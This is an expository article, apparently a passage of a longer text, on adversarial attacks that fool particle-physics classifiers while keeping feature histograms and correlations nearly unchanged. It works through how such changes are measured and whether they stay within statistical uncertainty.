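# Distribution-constrained adversarial attacks: fooling a classifier while feature distributions and correlations stay nearly unchanged

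## What a distribution-constrained attack is and why it was developed

A distribution-constrained adversarial attack alters the data given to a trained classifier so that many of its answers change while the dataset's overall statistics stay almost the same. The distribution of each measured quantity barely changes and, in stricter versions, neither does the correlation between each pair of quantities. Most of the work on such attacks dates from 2025 and 2026 and comes from particle physics, where researchers routinely use these same statistics to check simulated data against measured data. An altered dataset can pass this check and still cause the classifier to give wrong answers.

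### Adversarial examples and the loss gradient

A classifier takes an input $x$, here a row of numbers called features, and returns a class. In particle physics, each row is called an event and describes one collision or one jet (a narrow spray of particles produced by a collision). The loss function $L(\theta, x, y)$ is large when the classifier with parameters $\theta$ gives a poor answer for an input $x$ whose true class is $y$. Training adjusts $\theta$ until the average loss is low.

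An attacker instead holds $\theta$ fixed and changes $x$. Each entry of the gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives the rate at which the loss rises as one feature's value increases, so moving $x$ along the gradient makes the classifier's answer worse. An adversarial example is an input, made this way or by some other search, that differs only slightly from a real example but that the classifier gets wrong, often with high confidence.

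The simplest recipe is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced:

$$x^{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

The method keeps only the sign of each gradient entry, so every feature moves up or down by the same small amount $\varepsilon$. These small changes do so much damage because their effects add up. If a classifier computes a weighted sum of $n$ features with weights of average size $m$, moving every feature by $\varepsilon$ in the harmful direction shifts the sum by $\varepsilon m n$. The shift grows with the number of features, even though no single feature moves by more than $\varepsilon$. On photographs, Goodfellow and colleagues changed an image classifier's answer with $\varepsilon = 0.007$, about the smallest step that an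 8-bit image file can record.

Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient at each one. In the notation of Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, it reads

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\Big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\big)\Big)$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size and $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of changes that the attacker may make. The projection $\Pi$ moves the result back to the nearest permitted point whenever a step has gone too far. If the rule is "no feature may move by more than $\varepsilon$", projecting just means clipping each feature to that range. Everything that follows concerns the choice of this rule.

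### Counting successes

The usual score for an attack is its fooling ratio, and the literature has two versions of it. Bechtle, Flek and colleagues (2026), in *Shapes are not enough*, where they present an attack named CONSERVAttack, count all $N$ inputs and ask how many predictions changed:

$$\mathcal{F} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big(f(x_i') \neq f(x_i)\big)$$

Here $x_i'$ is the altered version of $x_i$, and $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. By contrast, Flek, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Fundamental Relations via Adversarial Attacks on Input Parameter Correlations*, report the share of initially correctly classified inputs that the classifier gets wrong after the attack. Their attack is called the Random Distribution Shuffle Attack (RDSA).

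The two definitions can give different numbers for the same attack. Suppose a classifier is right on 800 of 1,000 inputs, and an attack flips 600 of the correct answers and 100 of the wrong ones. The fooling ratio is 700/1,000, or 0.70, under the first definition and 600/800, or 0.75, under the second. With only two classes, flipping a wrong answer makes it right, yet this still counts as a success under the first definition. Fooling ratios from different papers are directly comparable only if the papers use the same definition.

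### Marginals, correlations and the joint distribution

The marginal distribution of a feature is its distribution over the dataset, ignoring the other features. In practice it is a histogram of one column. The joint distribution describes all features together, including every dependency among them. Marginal distributions omit these dependencies, and correlation captures only some of them. The ordinary (Pearson) coefficient measures how closely a pair of features follows a straight line, on a scale from −1 to 1, and is 0 when there is no linear trend.

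A toy example with four events shows how much a dataset can change while each feature's distribution stays the same. All three datasets have the same momentum column, and their energy columns contain the same four numbers in different orders.

| Event | Momentum | Energy, dataset A | Energy, dataset B | Energy, dataset C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 30 | 50 | 70 |
| 2 | 40 | 50 | 90 | 30 |
| 3 | 60 | 70 | 30 | 90 |
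| 4 | 80 | 90 | 70 | 50 |
| Correlation with momentum | | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The three datasets have identical histograms for each feature. The correlation distinguishes A from the other two, but B and C have the same correlation even though their data differ. A classifier that labels an event as signal when momentum is below 50 and energy is above 80 finds one signal event in B (the second) and none in C.

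With more features the gap widens quickly. One of the datasets that Bechtle and colleagues attack has 30 features, so checking every marginal and correlation takes 30 histograms and 435 coefficients. With just ten bins per feature, the joint distribution has $10^{30}$ cells. No experiment will produce enough data to fill them, so nobody can check the joint distribution cell by cell.

### Why a limit on each input suits photographs better than tables

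The natural way to judge whether a change to a photograph is small is to have a person look at that one photograph. Mądry and colleagues accordingly choose the set of permitted changes to images to capture perceptual similarity. Limiting how far each pixel may move is a crude way to approximate human vision, but human vision is the right thing to approximate. Standard demonstrations still rely on changes that people barely notice. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (2026), for instance, describes the phenomenon to be explained as a difference negligible to the naked eye that misleads the model.

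A person can't tell whether a simulated collision event is realistic by looking at its row of 30 momenta, angles and masses, and the event has no measured counterpart to compare it with. Physicists instead check histograms and, often, a correlation matrix, computed over many events at once. A per-input constraint, which limits how much each event can change, can therefore allow changes that these checks would detect and forbid changes that they would miss.

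A limit on the change to each event can be too loose to preserve the feature distributions. If a feature has standard deviation 1 in a sample of 100,000 events, its sample mean is uncertain by about 0.003. Adding 0.01 to every value barely changes any individual event but moves the mean by about three times its uncertainty. FGSM causes similar shifts against a linear classifier, because it pushes a given feature in the same direction for every event of a class. Saala, in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in High Energy Physics*, ran PGD at eight strengths on a jet classifier and compared the altered feature distributions with the originals using a $\chi^2$ test. The p-value was 0 at every strength, so the changes were obvious at the level of the dataset.

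A per-input constraint can also be too strict. From dataset B to dataset C, the energy of the second event drops from 90 to 30. Any sensible per-input constraint would forbid this change, even though every histogram stays the same.

Standard attacks may also produce physically impossible data, as Flek, Janik and colleagues (2025) point out in *MiniFool*. The attacks may return negative signals, which no detector records, or events that violate conservation laws. Even with extra bounds, they argue, the smallest change that flips the classifier's answer might not correspond to any physically possible event.

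A dataset-level constraint limits how much an attack changes the feature histograms and the correlation matrix, rather than how far it moves each input. Researchers measure the shift in the histograms with the Jensen-Shannon distance and the shift in the correlation matrix with the relative Frobenius change, both of which are zero when nothing has changed.

### How physicists check a simulation

These statistics matter because of how collider experiments train their classifiers. Real collisions have no labels, so physicists train on simulated ones, for which they know the underlying process. The simulation only approximates what happens, from the subnuclear reaction to the response of a detector many metres across, so a classifier may well learn a feature of the simulation that does not exist in nature.

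*AI Safety for High Energy Physics* (Nachman and Shimmin, 2019) describes the standard safeguard, which is to divide the data into a signal region and a control region. The signal region is where the process under study should show up, and analysts typically don't look at the data there until they have fixed their method. The control region contains little signal and consists of processes that physicists already understand. Analysts can compare simulation with measurement there without biasing the result, correct the simulation where it is off, and apply the corrected prediction to the signal region.

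Two analyses of data from ATLAS, one of the large detectors at CERN's Large Hadron Collider, illustrate the comparison. For *Evidence for the Higgs-boson Yukawa coupling to tau leptons* (2015), physicists plotted the input features of their classifier, a set of boosted decision trees, against the measured data. They judged all the distributions "well described" and took this as grounds for confidence in the background model. *Search for flavour-changing neutral-current couplings between the top quark and the Higgs* (2024) used a neural network and a similar check. The analysts kept events with a network score below 0.5, which limits signal contamination to at most 10%. They fitted the simulation to the data, applied the fit's corrections to the input features, then compared the most important features with measurement and observed no discrepancies.

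Both of these compare marginals. Bechtle and colleagues report that analysts in the field also routinely examine linear correlations between pairs of features, and perhaps a few two-dimensional distributions, but rarely go further. Analysts usually also compare the distribution of the classifier's output, which would normally reveal a disturbance that flipped most answers in the control region. But agreement in the regions they compare doesn't rule out a different error in the simulation of the signal region.

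### An attacker who stands for unknown errors

In most research on adversarial examples, the attacker is a person with a motive, such as someone who wants a self-driving car to misread a road sign. In particle physics, security concerns are "of very little to no importance", according to Bechtle and colleagues, and the attack instead represents errors in the simulation that physicists have overlooked or do not know about. If an algorithm can find a distortion that passes every routine check and ruins the classifier's performance, then a simulation that passes those checks could still contain a distortion of that kind.

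Nachman and Shimmin had this idea in 2019 and described the attacker as a "demon" that sits between the physical process and its observation. They tested it on a classifier that distinguishes jets produced by a decaying Z boson (signal) from ordinary jets (background). They trained a second neural network to make small changes to the momenta and directions of the particles in each jet, so that signal jets would look like background to the classifier. For background jets, the changes had to leave the mass, the transverse momentum (the momentum perpendicular to the beam) and the classifier output nearly unchanged. In a mock validation, the altered data in the control region agreed with the unaltered simulation within statistical error for all three quantities. In the signal region, the sensitivity to a discovery was about 25% lower than expected from the simulation.

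That result applies to a network trained on roughly 200 low-level features. A network with four physically motivated features was a weaker classifier, and its expected sensitivity was off by about 15%. The attack barely affected the low-level network when its training was stopped early, at the point where it performed only as well as the four-feature one. This pattern did not hold for every random initialisation, so it is suggestive at best. Still, it fits the worry behind this line of work, which is that deep networks owe their advantage to subtle dependencies among many features, and that routine checks miss those dependencies.

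One objection is that simulation errors do not depend on the classifier's gradient, so they are very unlikely to line up with it. Nachman and Shimmin accept this and treat the damage as a worst case, possibly a very pessimistic one. They also note that no one can show that a given attack is the strongest possible, so a successful attack gives only a lower bound on the worst case. A fooling ratio therefore does not estimate the error in a physics result.

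For practical reasons, their demon still preserved the mass and momentum of each jet, although only the distributions can be checked. Near the end of the paper, they suggest dropping this per-jet constraint and looking for adversarial examples that bear little resemblance to any original jet but preserve the properties of large batches or the entire dataset. Later work broadly fits this description.

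### From RDSA to the uncertainty-constrained attack

Four attacks followed in 2025 and 2026, from overlapping groups of researchers at Bonn and Aachen. RDSA, the first, appeared in January 2025. It keeps the marginals but deliberately breaks the correlations, so it passes a check of the histograms alone but fails one that includes the correlation matrix. MiniFool, from November 2025, was developed for IceCube, a neutrino observatory at the South Pole. It is strictly speaking a per-input attack, which weighs each change against the measurement uncertainty of the feature. CONSERVAttack, from March 2026, returned to the dataset level and added the limit on linear correlations that RDSA lacks.

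In *Uncovering Hidden Systematics in Neural Network Models for High Energy Physics* (May 2026), Flek, Jungs and colleagues argued that attacks that constrain only the statistics may use distortions that no detector or modelling error would ever produce, which leaves the meaning of their fooling ratios unclear. They also argued that MiniFool, which respects measurement uncertainty, can shift a feature the same way across the whole sample, making the change detectable in the histogram. Their uncertainty-constrained attack imposes both kinds of limit. It changes only 2–3% of predictions, whereas CONSERVAttack reaches an average of 89% on one of its tasks, though the data and networks differ between the two studies.

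## Measuring changes in feature distributions and correlations

In CONSERVAttack, Bechtle and colleagues use the Jensen-Shannon distance $D_{\mathrm{JS}}$ and the relative Frobenius change $\Delta_F$. Both are easy to compute, but it is not obvious what value of either counts as large. A Jensen-Shannon distance of 0.02 can be indistinguishable from noise in one dataset and easy to detect in another.

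### The Jensen-Shannon distance

Take one feature, sort its values into $K$ bins, and divide the count in each bin by the number of inputs. This gives a list of fractions $p_1, \dots, p_K$ that sum to 1. The same bins applied to the altered data give a second list, $q_1, \dots, q_K$. The Kullback-Leibler divergence compares the two:

$$D(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \ln\frac{p_k}{q_k}$$

It is zero when the lists are identical and positive otherwise. As a measure of distance it has two drawbacks. Swapping $p$ and $q$ generally changes the result, and a single bin that is empty in $q$ but not in $p$ makes it infinite. Stewart (2019), in *Jensen-Shannon Divergence*, presents the Jensen-Shannon divergence as a remedy for both. It compares each list with their average, $m = (p+q)/2$, which is never zero in a bin where either list has an entry. The Jensen-Shannon distance is its square root:

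$$D_{\mathrm{JS}} = \sqrt{\frac{D(p\,\|\,m) + D(q\,\|\,m)}{2}}$$

The square root of the divergence is a metric, as Ré and Azad (2014) note in *Generalization of Entropy Based Divergence Measures for Symbolic Sequence Analysis*. So if an attack proceeds in several steps, the final histogram's distance from the original can't exceed the sum of the distances covered in the steps.

The largest possible value of $D_{\mathrm{JS}}$ is $\sqrt{\ln 2} \approx 0.833$, reached when the two histograms share no occupied bins. Some authors use base-2 logarithms, which make the maximum 1 and every distance about 20% larger. In the RDSA paper, Flek and colleagues computed $D_{\mathrm{JS}}$ with Python's SciPy library, which uses the natural logarithm by default. All values below use natural logarithms too.

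For a small example, suppose a feature fills four bins equally, so that $p = (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25)$. An attack moves 5% of all inputs from the first bin to the second, which gives $q = (0.20, 0.30, 0.25, 0.25)$ and $m = (0.225, 0.275, 0.25, 0.25)$. Then

$$D(p\,\|\,m) = 0.25\ln\tfrac{0.25}{0.225} + 0.25\ln\tfrac{0.25}{0.275} \approx 0.00251$$

$$D(q\,\|\,m) = 0.20\ln\tfrac{0.20}{0.225} + 0.30\ln\tfrac{0.30}{0.275} \approx 0.00255$$

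The average is 0.00253, and its square root is $D_{\mathrm{JS}} \approx 0.050$.

An approximation makes such values easier to read. When the two histograms are close,

$$D_{\mathrm{JS}}^2 \approx \frac{1}{8}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{(p_k - q_k)^2}{p_k}$$

so $D_{\mathrm{JS}}$ is roughly the typical relative change in a bin's content divided by 2.8 (that is, by $\sqrt{8}$). "Typical" here means the root-mean-square, with fuller bins counting for more. In the example, two bins change by 20% and two don't change, which makes a root-mean-square of 14% and again a distance of 0.05. By the same rule, a $D_{\mathrm{JS}}$ of 0.02 means that bins typically gain or lose about 5.7% of their content.

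### How bins and spikes change the result

The same alteration can produce very different distances with different bins. In the example, 5% of the inputs move from the first bin to the second. If an analyst merges these two bins, no input crosses a boundary and $D_{\mathrm{JS}}$ is 0. If the analyst instead splits every bin into ten, the distance depends on which narrow bins the inputs leave and enter. It is still 0.050 if they leave ten narrow bins evenly and enter ten others evenly, but it rises to 0.147 if they empty two narrow bins and double the content of two others. Merging bins never increases the distance, so an attack always appears to preserve the distribution at least as well after bins are merged as before.

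The number of bins also differs between experiments within the same paper. For the main attack on their Higgs dataset, Bechtle and colleagues used 200 bins per feature. They used 100 when they trained a detector against the attack, and 30 when they replaced the Pearson correlation with a non-linear measure. Distances from these runs are not strictly comparable.

The edges of the bins matter as well as their number. Suppose a momentum falls off exponentially with a mean of 50, and a single outlier at 10,000 sets the range of the histogram. Two hundred bins of equal width are then each 50 wide. The first contains 63% of the events and the first five contain more than 99%, so the histogram has little more resolution than one with five bins. Karasan and Hekimoğlu (2026), in *Statistical Properties and Power Analysis of Divergence Measures*, study the same measure for detecting drift in banks'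 credit-risk models. They advise against equal-width bins for skewed data, prefer bins that each contain the same number of inputs, and recommend reporting results for several numbers of bins. The histograms in RDSA come close to having equal counts, because Flek and colleagues chose the bin sizes so that each bin has a similar statistical uncertainty. They noted that this is impossible for features that aren't continuous.

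Many physics features are not fully continuous. In one task from their study of the uncertainty-constrained attack, Flek and colleagues describe each jet by up to 50 particle tracks and fill unused places with zeros. The histogram of such a feature has a spike at exactly zero. Suppose 40% of the values sit in the spike and an attack moves them all to 0.001. If 0 and 0.001 fall into the same bin, $D_{\mathrm{JS}}$ is 0, even though 0.001 almost never occurred in the original data. If a bin edge separates them and the neighbouring bin was empty, $D_{\mathrm{JS}}$ is $\sqrt{0.4 \ln 2} \approx 0.53$, almost two thirds of the maximum.

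Counts cause the same problem. Bechtle and colleagues describe all 30 features of the Higgs dataset as continuous, but one of them is the number of jets in the event. A change from 2 jets to 2.01 is physically meaningless, and it shows up in a histogram only if a bin edge lies between the two values. RDSA also produced larger distances on weather data, up to about 0.1, compared with about 0.01 on typical physics tasks. Flek and colleagues suggest that this may be due to features with few distinct values and to the imbalance between rainy and dry days.

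### Pearson correlation and the relative Frobenius change

The Pearson correlation between features $j$ and $k$ is their covariance divided by the product of their standard deviations:

$$r_{jk} = \frac{\sum_i (x_{ij} - \bar{x}_j)(x_{ik} - \bar{x}_k)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_{ij} - \bar{x}_j)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (x_{ik} - \bar{x}_k)^2}}$$

Here $x_{ij}$ is the value of feature $j$ in event $i$, and $\bar{x}_j$ is the mean of feature $j$. With $d$ features, these coefficients form a symmetric $d \times d$ correlation matrix $C$, whose diagonal entries are 1 because every feature correlates perfectly with itself.

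The Frobenius norm measures the overall size of a matrix in the way that ordinary length measures a vector, by adding the squares of all entries and taking the root:

$$\|A\|_F = \sqrt{\sum_{j}\sum_{k} a_{jk}^2}$$

The relative Frobenius change divides the size of the change in the correlation matrix by the size of the original:

$$\Delta_F = \frac{\|C_{\mathrm{adv}} - C_{\mathrm{clean}}\|_F}{\|C_{\mathrm{clean}}\|_F}$$

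Suppose that three features have the correlations on the left before an attack and those on the right after it:

$$C_{\mathrm{clean}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.5 & 0.2 \\ 0.5 & 1 & 0 \\ 0.2 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad C_{\mathrm{adv}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.4 & 0.2 \\ 0.4 & 1 & 0.1 \\ 0.2 & 0.1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Two correlations have changed by 0.1, and each appears twice in the matrix, so the numerator is $\sqrt{4 \times 0.01} = 0.2$. The squares of the original entries sum to 3.58, so the denominator is $\sqrt{3.58} \approx 1.89$ and $\Delta_F \approx 0.106$.

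The RDSA paper instead measures the change in correlations as the average absolute change per matrix entry. In the same example, this is $4 \times 0.1 / 9 \approx 0.044$. The average includes the diagonal entries, which cannot change, so it is lower than the average change per pair of features, 0.067. The published numbers for RDSA and CONSERVAttack are therefore not directly comparable.

Very different changes to the correlation matrix can produce the same $\Delta_F$. Suppose that only two of 30 features correlate, with a coefficient of 0.8. If an attack reduces this coefficient to 0 and leaves the other 434 coefficients unchanged, $\Delta_F$ is about 0.20, and anyone looking at the matrix would notice the change. If all 30 features are initially uncorrelated and every coefficient moves by 0.037, $\Delta_F$ is also about 0.20, but the change would be practically invisible on a colour scale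 from −1 to 1.

### Distance correlation

A Pearson coefficient of 0 rules out a linear trend between two features, but not other kinds of dependence. For example, if $x$ is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability and $y = x^2$, then $x$ determines $y$ completely, but the coefficient is 0 because $y$ has the same value at $x = −1$ and $x = 1$.

Székely, Rizzo and Bakirov introduced a measure without this limitation in *Measuring and testing dependence by correlation of distances* (2008). Distance correlation lies between 0 and 1 and is 0 only if the two variables are independent. *Partial Distance Correlation with Methods for Dissimilarities* (2013) specifies that this guarantee requires finite first moments, which in practice excludes only variables with extremely heavy tails.

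The recipe is short enough to explain in an elevator, according to *Introducing the discussion paper by Székely and Rizzo* (2010). Write down the distance between every pair of $x$ values in a matrix, and do the same for $y$. Centre each matrix by subtracting its row and column means and adding back the overall mean, so that every row and column averages zero. Then multiply the two matrices entry by entry and average the products. The result is the squared distance covariance. For $x = (-1, 0, 1)$ and $y = (1, 0, 1)$, the centred matrices are

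$$A = \frac{1}{9}\begin{pmatrix} -10 & 2 & 8 \\ 2 & -4 & 2 \\ 8 & 2 & -10 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad B = \frac{1}{9}\begin{pmatrix} -2 & 4 & -2 \\ 4 & -8 & 4 \\ -2 & 4 & -2 \end{pmatrix}$$

The average product is 0.099. The squared entries of $A$ and $B$ average 0.494 and 0.198. Dividing 0.099 by the square root of the product of these two averages normalises it, as in Pearson correlation, and gives 0.316. The distance correlation is the square root of 0.316, which is 0.56.

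Bechtle and colleagues ran a version of CONSERVAttack that limits changes in distance correlation instead of Pearson correlation. Their claim that this ensures the preservation of linear and non-linear dependencies is too strong, because the form of a dependence can change while its strength, which the coefficient measures, stays the same. In the four-event example from the previous section, the energies in dataset C are 120 minus the energies in dataset B. Mirroring a variable does not change the distances between its values, so momentum and energy have a distance correlation of 0.62 in both datasets, even though a classifier can give them different answers. Distance correlation also has no sign. Reversing the energies in dataset A turns a perfect rising line into a perfect falling one, which changes the Pearson coefficient from 1 to −1 but leaves the distance correlation at 1. In this respect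 the non-linear constraint is looser than the linear one, although an attack that takes small steps under a tight limit would have trouble getting from one line to the other.

A matrix of distance correlations also measures only pairwise dependence. If $x$ and $y$ are independent fair coin flips with values ±1 and $z = xy$, every pair is independent and all the pairwise coefficients are 0, even though any two of the variables determine the third.

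The practical obstacle is the amount of computation, since 50,000 events have 1.25 billion pairwise distances per feature. Bechtle and colleagues therefore attacked far fewer events in this version, 2,500 to train their detector and 1,000 to test it.

### What chance alone does to the Jensen-Shannon distance

Two samples from the same distribution almost never have identical histograms, so the $D_{\mathrm{JS}}$ between them is almost always positive, even though the true divergence is zero. Stewart shows that the histogram estimate of the divergence is biased upward, and that the leading term of this bias grows with the number of bins and is inversely proportional to the sample size. She corrects for the bias with the jackknife, which recomputes the estimate with each input left out in turn.

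The size of the chance contribution follows from a standard result. Harsha, Ravi and Koch (2026), in *Second-Order Asymptotics of Two-Sample Tests*, identify $4n D_{\mathrm{JS}}^2$ as the likelihood-ratio statistic for two samples of $n$ inputs each, which measures how much better two separate distributions fit the data than one shared distribution does. If the samples are independent and really do come from the same distribution, then for large $n$

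$$4n\,D_{\mathrm{JS}}^2 \;\sim\; \chi^2_{K-1}$$

The right-hand side is the chi-square distribution with $K-1$ degrees of freedom, the distribution of a sum of $K-1$ independent squared standard normal variables. It has mean $K-1$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{2(K-1)}$. *Analysis of symbolic sequences using the Jensen-Shannon divergence* (Grosse, Bernaola-Galvan and colleagues, 2002) gave an earlier approximation of this kind, deriving the mean, variance and distribution of the divergence for random sequences.

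Karasan and Hekimoğlu derive the same law for samples of unequal size and check it on 10,000 simulated pairs of samples with ten bins. The squared distance averaged 0.0023, as the formula predicts. They give the sample size as 500, but both the predicted and simulated averages correspond to 1,000. They recommend at least 400 inputs per sample and at least 5 expected inputs in every bin, or 10 for skewed distributions. With 200 inputs per sample, a test at the 5% level gave false alarms in about 4.3% of cases, so it is slightly conservative.

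The table applies the formula to 200 bins, so its entries are calculations, not published measurements. They assume independent samples of equal size and enough events in every bin. A "true shift of 0.02" means the underlying distributions are 0.02 apart, without sampling noise.

| | $n = 5{,}000$ | $n = 50{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|
| Typical $D_{\mathrm{JS}}$ from chance alone | 0.100 | 0.032 |
| Value that chance exceeds 5% of the time | 0.108 | 0.034 |
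| Amount that a true shift of 0.02 adds to $4nD_{\mathrm{JS}}^2$ | 8 | 80 |
| The same in standard deviations | 0.4 | 4.0 |
| Probability that a 5% test detects the shift | 11% | 96% |

At 50,000 events, the shift is easy to detect even though it is smaller than the chance level of 0.032, because chance contributions vary little from one pair of samples to the next. Without the shift, the statistic averages 199 with a standard deviation of 20, so the 279 expected with the shift stands out clearly. The expected distance rises only from about 0.032 to 0.037, which looks harmless to anyone who doesn't know how little it varies by chance. At 5,000 events, the same shift is almost undetectable.

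Switching to a different divergence would not make the test much more sensitive. Harsha and colleagues prove that a large family of divergences, including Kullback-Leibler and Jensen-Shannon, all have the same probability of missing a real difference, up to the second-order term in large samples. The choice of bins matters more. If a normally distributed feature shifts by 0.03 standard deviations, its $D_{\mathrm{JS}}$ is only about 0.011. With 50,000 events per sample and 200 bins, that raises the statistic by 1.1 standard deviations, which is too little to notice. Yet comparing the two means finds a difference of 4.7 standard errors. The binned test is less sensitive because it includes the noise from all 200 bins, although only the mean has changed. A low $D_{\mathrm{JS}}$ therefore doesn't guarantee that more ordinary tests will find nothing.

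### What chance alone does to the correlation matrix

For two nearly independent features, a correlation estimated from $n$ events has a standard error of about $1/\sqrt{n}$. The difference between the correlations in two independent samples of 50,000 events each therefore has a standard error of $\sqrt{2/50{,}000} \approx 0.0063$. With 30 uncorrelated features, these sampling fluctuations alone produce a $\Delta_F$ of about 0.034, or 0.11 with 5,000 events per sample.

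To translate a given $\Delta_F$ into a change per correlation, note that the norm of a $30 \times 30$ correlation matrix is at least $\sqrt{30}$, because of the ones on its diagonal. The matrix has $30 \times 29 = 870$ entries off the diagonal, and only these can change. Hence

$$\text{root-mean-square change} = \frac{\Delta_F\,\|C_{\mathrm{clean}}\|_F}{\sqrt{870}} \;\geq\; \frac{\Delta_F}{\sqrt{29}}$$

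For $\Delta_F = 0.2$, the right-hand side is 0.037, which is about six standard errors when each sample has 50,000 events and 1.9 when each has 5,000. A change of 1.9 standard errors would be unremarkable for one correlation, but as an average over 435 correlations it is far outside what chance produces. If the original features are strongly correlated, the norm is larger and so is the change.

These figures are again calculations. The standard error is for nearly independent features. It is smaller for normally distributed features with a strong correlation, and can be considerably larger for features with a few extreme values.

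### Are the changes within statistical uncertainty?

Bechtle and colleagues state that their attack keeps all marginal distributions and correlations well within their expected statistical uncertainties. They base this claim on visual inspection of the histograms and correlation matrices, not on a statistical test, and write that there is "no set threshold" for interpreting the two measures in terms of statistical significance.

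On the Higgs task, the average $D_{\mathrm{JS}}$ stayed below 0.02 in all but one run. This cannot be judged against the 0.032 that chance produces at 50,000 events, because the clean and altered datasets contain the same events. An attack that changed nothing would score exactly 0. In their later study, Flek and colleagues give a related warning that the uncertainties of the original and altered samples are highly correlated.

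In physics, the important check compares the altered simulation with measured data, which are an independent sample. Their histograms already differ by chance, and the attack adds its own changes. At 50,000 events per sample, a distance of 0.02 between the clean and altered versions adds about 80 to the expected statistic, unless the attack's changes happen to cancel the random fluctuations of the simulated sample. This is the four standard deviations from the table, for a single feature. A distance of 0.01 would add only 20, or one standard deviation. The result therefore depends heavily on how far below 0.02 the attack stays and on the sample size. Bechtle and colleagues trained their classifier on roughly 150,000 simulated events, so 50,000 is a plausible size for a test sample, but a control region in a real analysis may well contain only a few thousand.

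The correlations are harder to reconcile with the claim. The reported $\Delta_F$ on the same task is below 0.2, and a value near that limit means that a typical correlation changed by six standard errors or more. It is unclear what the reported number represents, though, because Bechtle and colleagues say that they average both measures over all input features. This makes sense for $D_{\mathrm{JS}}$, since every feature has its own histogram, but $\Delta_F$, as they define it, is already a single number for the entire matrix. They may have computed the relative change separately for each row of the matrix, which contains one feature's correlations with all the others, and then averaged the rows. In that case the bound of 0.037 still holds.

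In one place, however, the paper describes the plotted quantity as the Frobenius norm of the difference between the matrices, without dividing by the norm of the original. A value of 0.2 would then correspond to a change of only 0.007 per correlation, about one standard error at 50,000 events. A change that small would not stand out in any single coefficient, but a test that pools all 435 could still detect it. The formula and the symbol $\Delta_F$ in the results both indicate the relative version, so the larger change per correlation is more likely to be correct.

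An analyst could still miss the attack. A histogram with 50,000 events in 200 bins has about 250 events per bin, and the counts in two independent samples typically differ by 9% from chance alone. The attack changes the counts by at most about 6% on average, so the altered histogram looks normal by eye, and only a test that combines the differences across all bins reveals the change. A shift of 0.037 in a correlation is equally invisible in a colour-coded matrix. If physicists check simulations mainly by looking at plots, the attack passes their check, even though it might fail a stricter one.

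Physicists also don't expect simulation and data to agree within statistical uncertainty alone. They add systematic uncertainties, estimated by varying the event generator, the model of jet formation, and the simulated detector response. In a bin with 2,500 events, the difference between two samples has a statistical uncertainty of about 71 events. Adding a 5% systematic uncertainty (125 events) in quadrature raises the total to 144, so a discrepancy has to be twice as large to stand out. With 250 events per bin, the same 5% raises the total only from 22 to 26. The systematic uncertainty stays at 5% as the experiment collects more data, so in large samples the chi-square figures above reflect a much stricter standard than a real analysis would apply.

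How much room this leaves for an attack depends on the shape of the changes it makes. A systematic error usually moves many neighbouring bins together. For an exponentially falling momentum distribution, a 2% error in the momentum scale gives a $D_{\mathrm{JS}}$ of about 0.007, and a 5.7% error gives 0.02. An attack can also reach 0.02 by raising one bin and lowering the next, a pattern that no plausible calibration error would produce. An analyst who allows each bin to vary independently by 5% would accept this pattern, but one who models the systematic error as a smooth shift could reject it. The uncertainty-constrained attack partly addresses this problem by combining a binned chi-square penalty with limits based on each feature's measurement uncertainty.

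## Which altered inputs the constraints allow

Limits on the histograms and the correlation matrix permit far larger changes to individual inputs than the usual per-input limits do, including some changes that would fool a perfect classifier. A fooling ratio is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the attack's admissible set, which contains all the altered datasets that satisfy its constraints.

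### Separate limits and shared limits

Let $x_{ij}$ be the value of feature $j$ in input $i$ and $x'_{ij}$ the value after the attack. A typical per-input limit allows every dataset in

$$\mathcal{A}_{\text{input}} = \big\{X' : |x'_{ij} - x_{ij}| \leq \varepsilon \ \text{ for all } i, j\big\}$$

while a dataset-level limit allows every dataset in

$$\mathcal{A}_{\text{data}} = \big\{X' : D_{\mathrm{JS}} \leq \tau \ \text{ for every feature, and } \Delta_F \leq \kappa\big\}$$

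where $\tau$ and $\kappa$ are the tolerances. *Pointwise* and *distributional* are the usual names for attacks of these two kinds in the literature on robust optimisation, for instance in *Distributional Adversarial Attacks and Training in Deep Hedging* (2025).

Under the per-input limit, each altered input must stay within a small box around the original, so an attack can treat inputs one at a time. The dataset-level limit sets no such box for individual inputs, so one event's energy may drop from 90 to 30 if another's rises from 30 to 90.

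Such an exchange leaves every histogram exactly unchanged, whatever the bins, because the energy column still contains the same numbers. It does affect correlations. If events $a$ and $b$ exchange their values of feature $j$, the correlation of $j$ with another feature $k$ changes by

$$\Delta r_{jk} = -\frac{(x_{aj} - x_{bj})(x_{ak} - x_{bk})}{n\, s_j s_k}$$

where $n$ is the number of events and $s_j$ and $s_k$ are the standard deviations. For two events that lie two standard deviations apart in both features, in a dataset of 50,000, this is 0.00008. The sign depends on the pair. The correlation falls if one event has the higher value of both features, and rises if each event is higher in one of them. An attack can therefore combine exchanges whose effects on the correlations cancel.

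With few events, cancelling is difficult. In the toy example, the four energies can be assigned to the four momenta in 24 ways, and only two of these, datasets B and C, have a correlation of exactly 0. With thousands of events and a small tolerance, the number of permitted arrangements is extremely large.

### How much the two statistics leave free

Suppose each of $d$ features has $K$ bins. The joint histogram has $K^d$ cells, and since their fractions sum to 1, it takes $K^d - 1$ numbers to specify it. The marginals fix $K - 1$ numbers per feature. Each correlation then fixes one more, if the midpoint of each bin stands for all the values in it. This leaves

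$$K^d - 1 - d(K-1) - \frac{d(d-1)}{2}$$

numbers free. With ten bins per feature, the count is as follows.

| | $d = 2$ | $d = 3$ | $d = 30$ |
|---|---|---|---|
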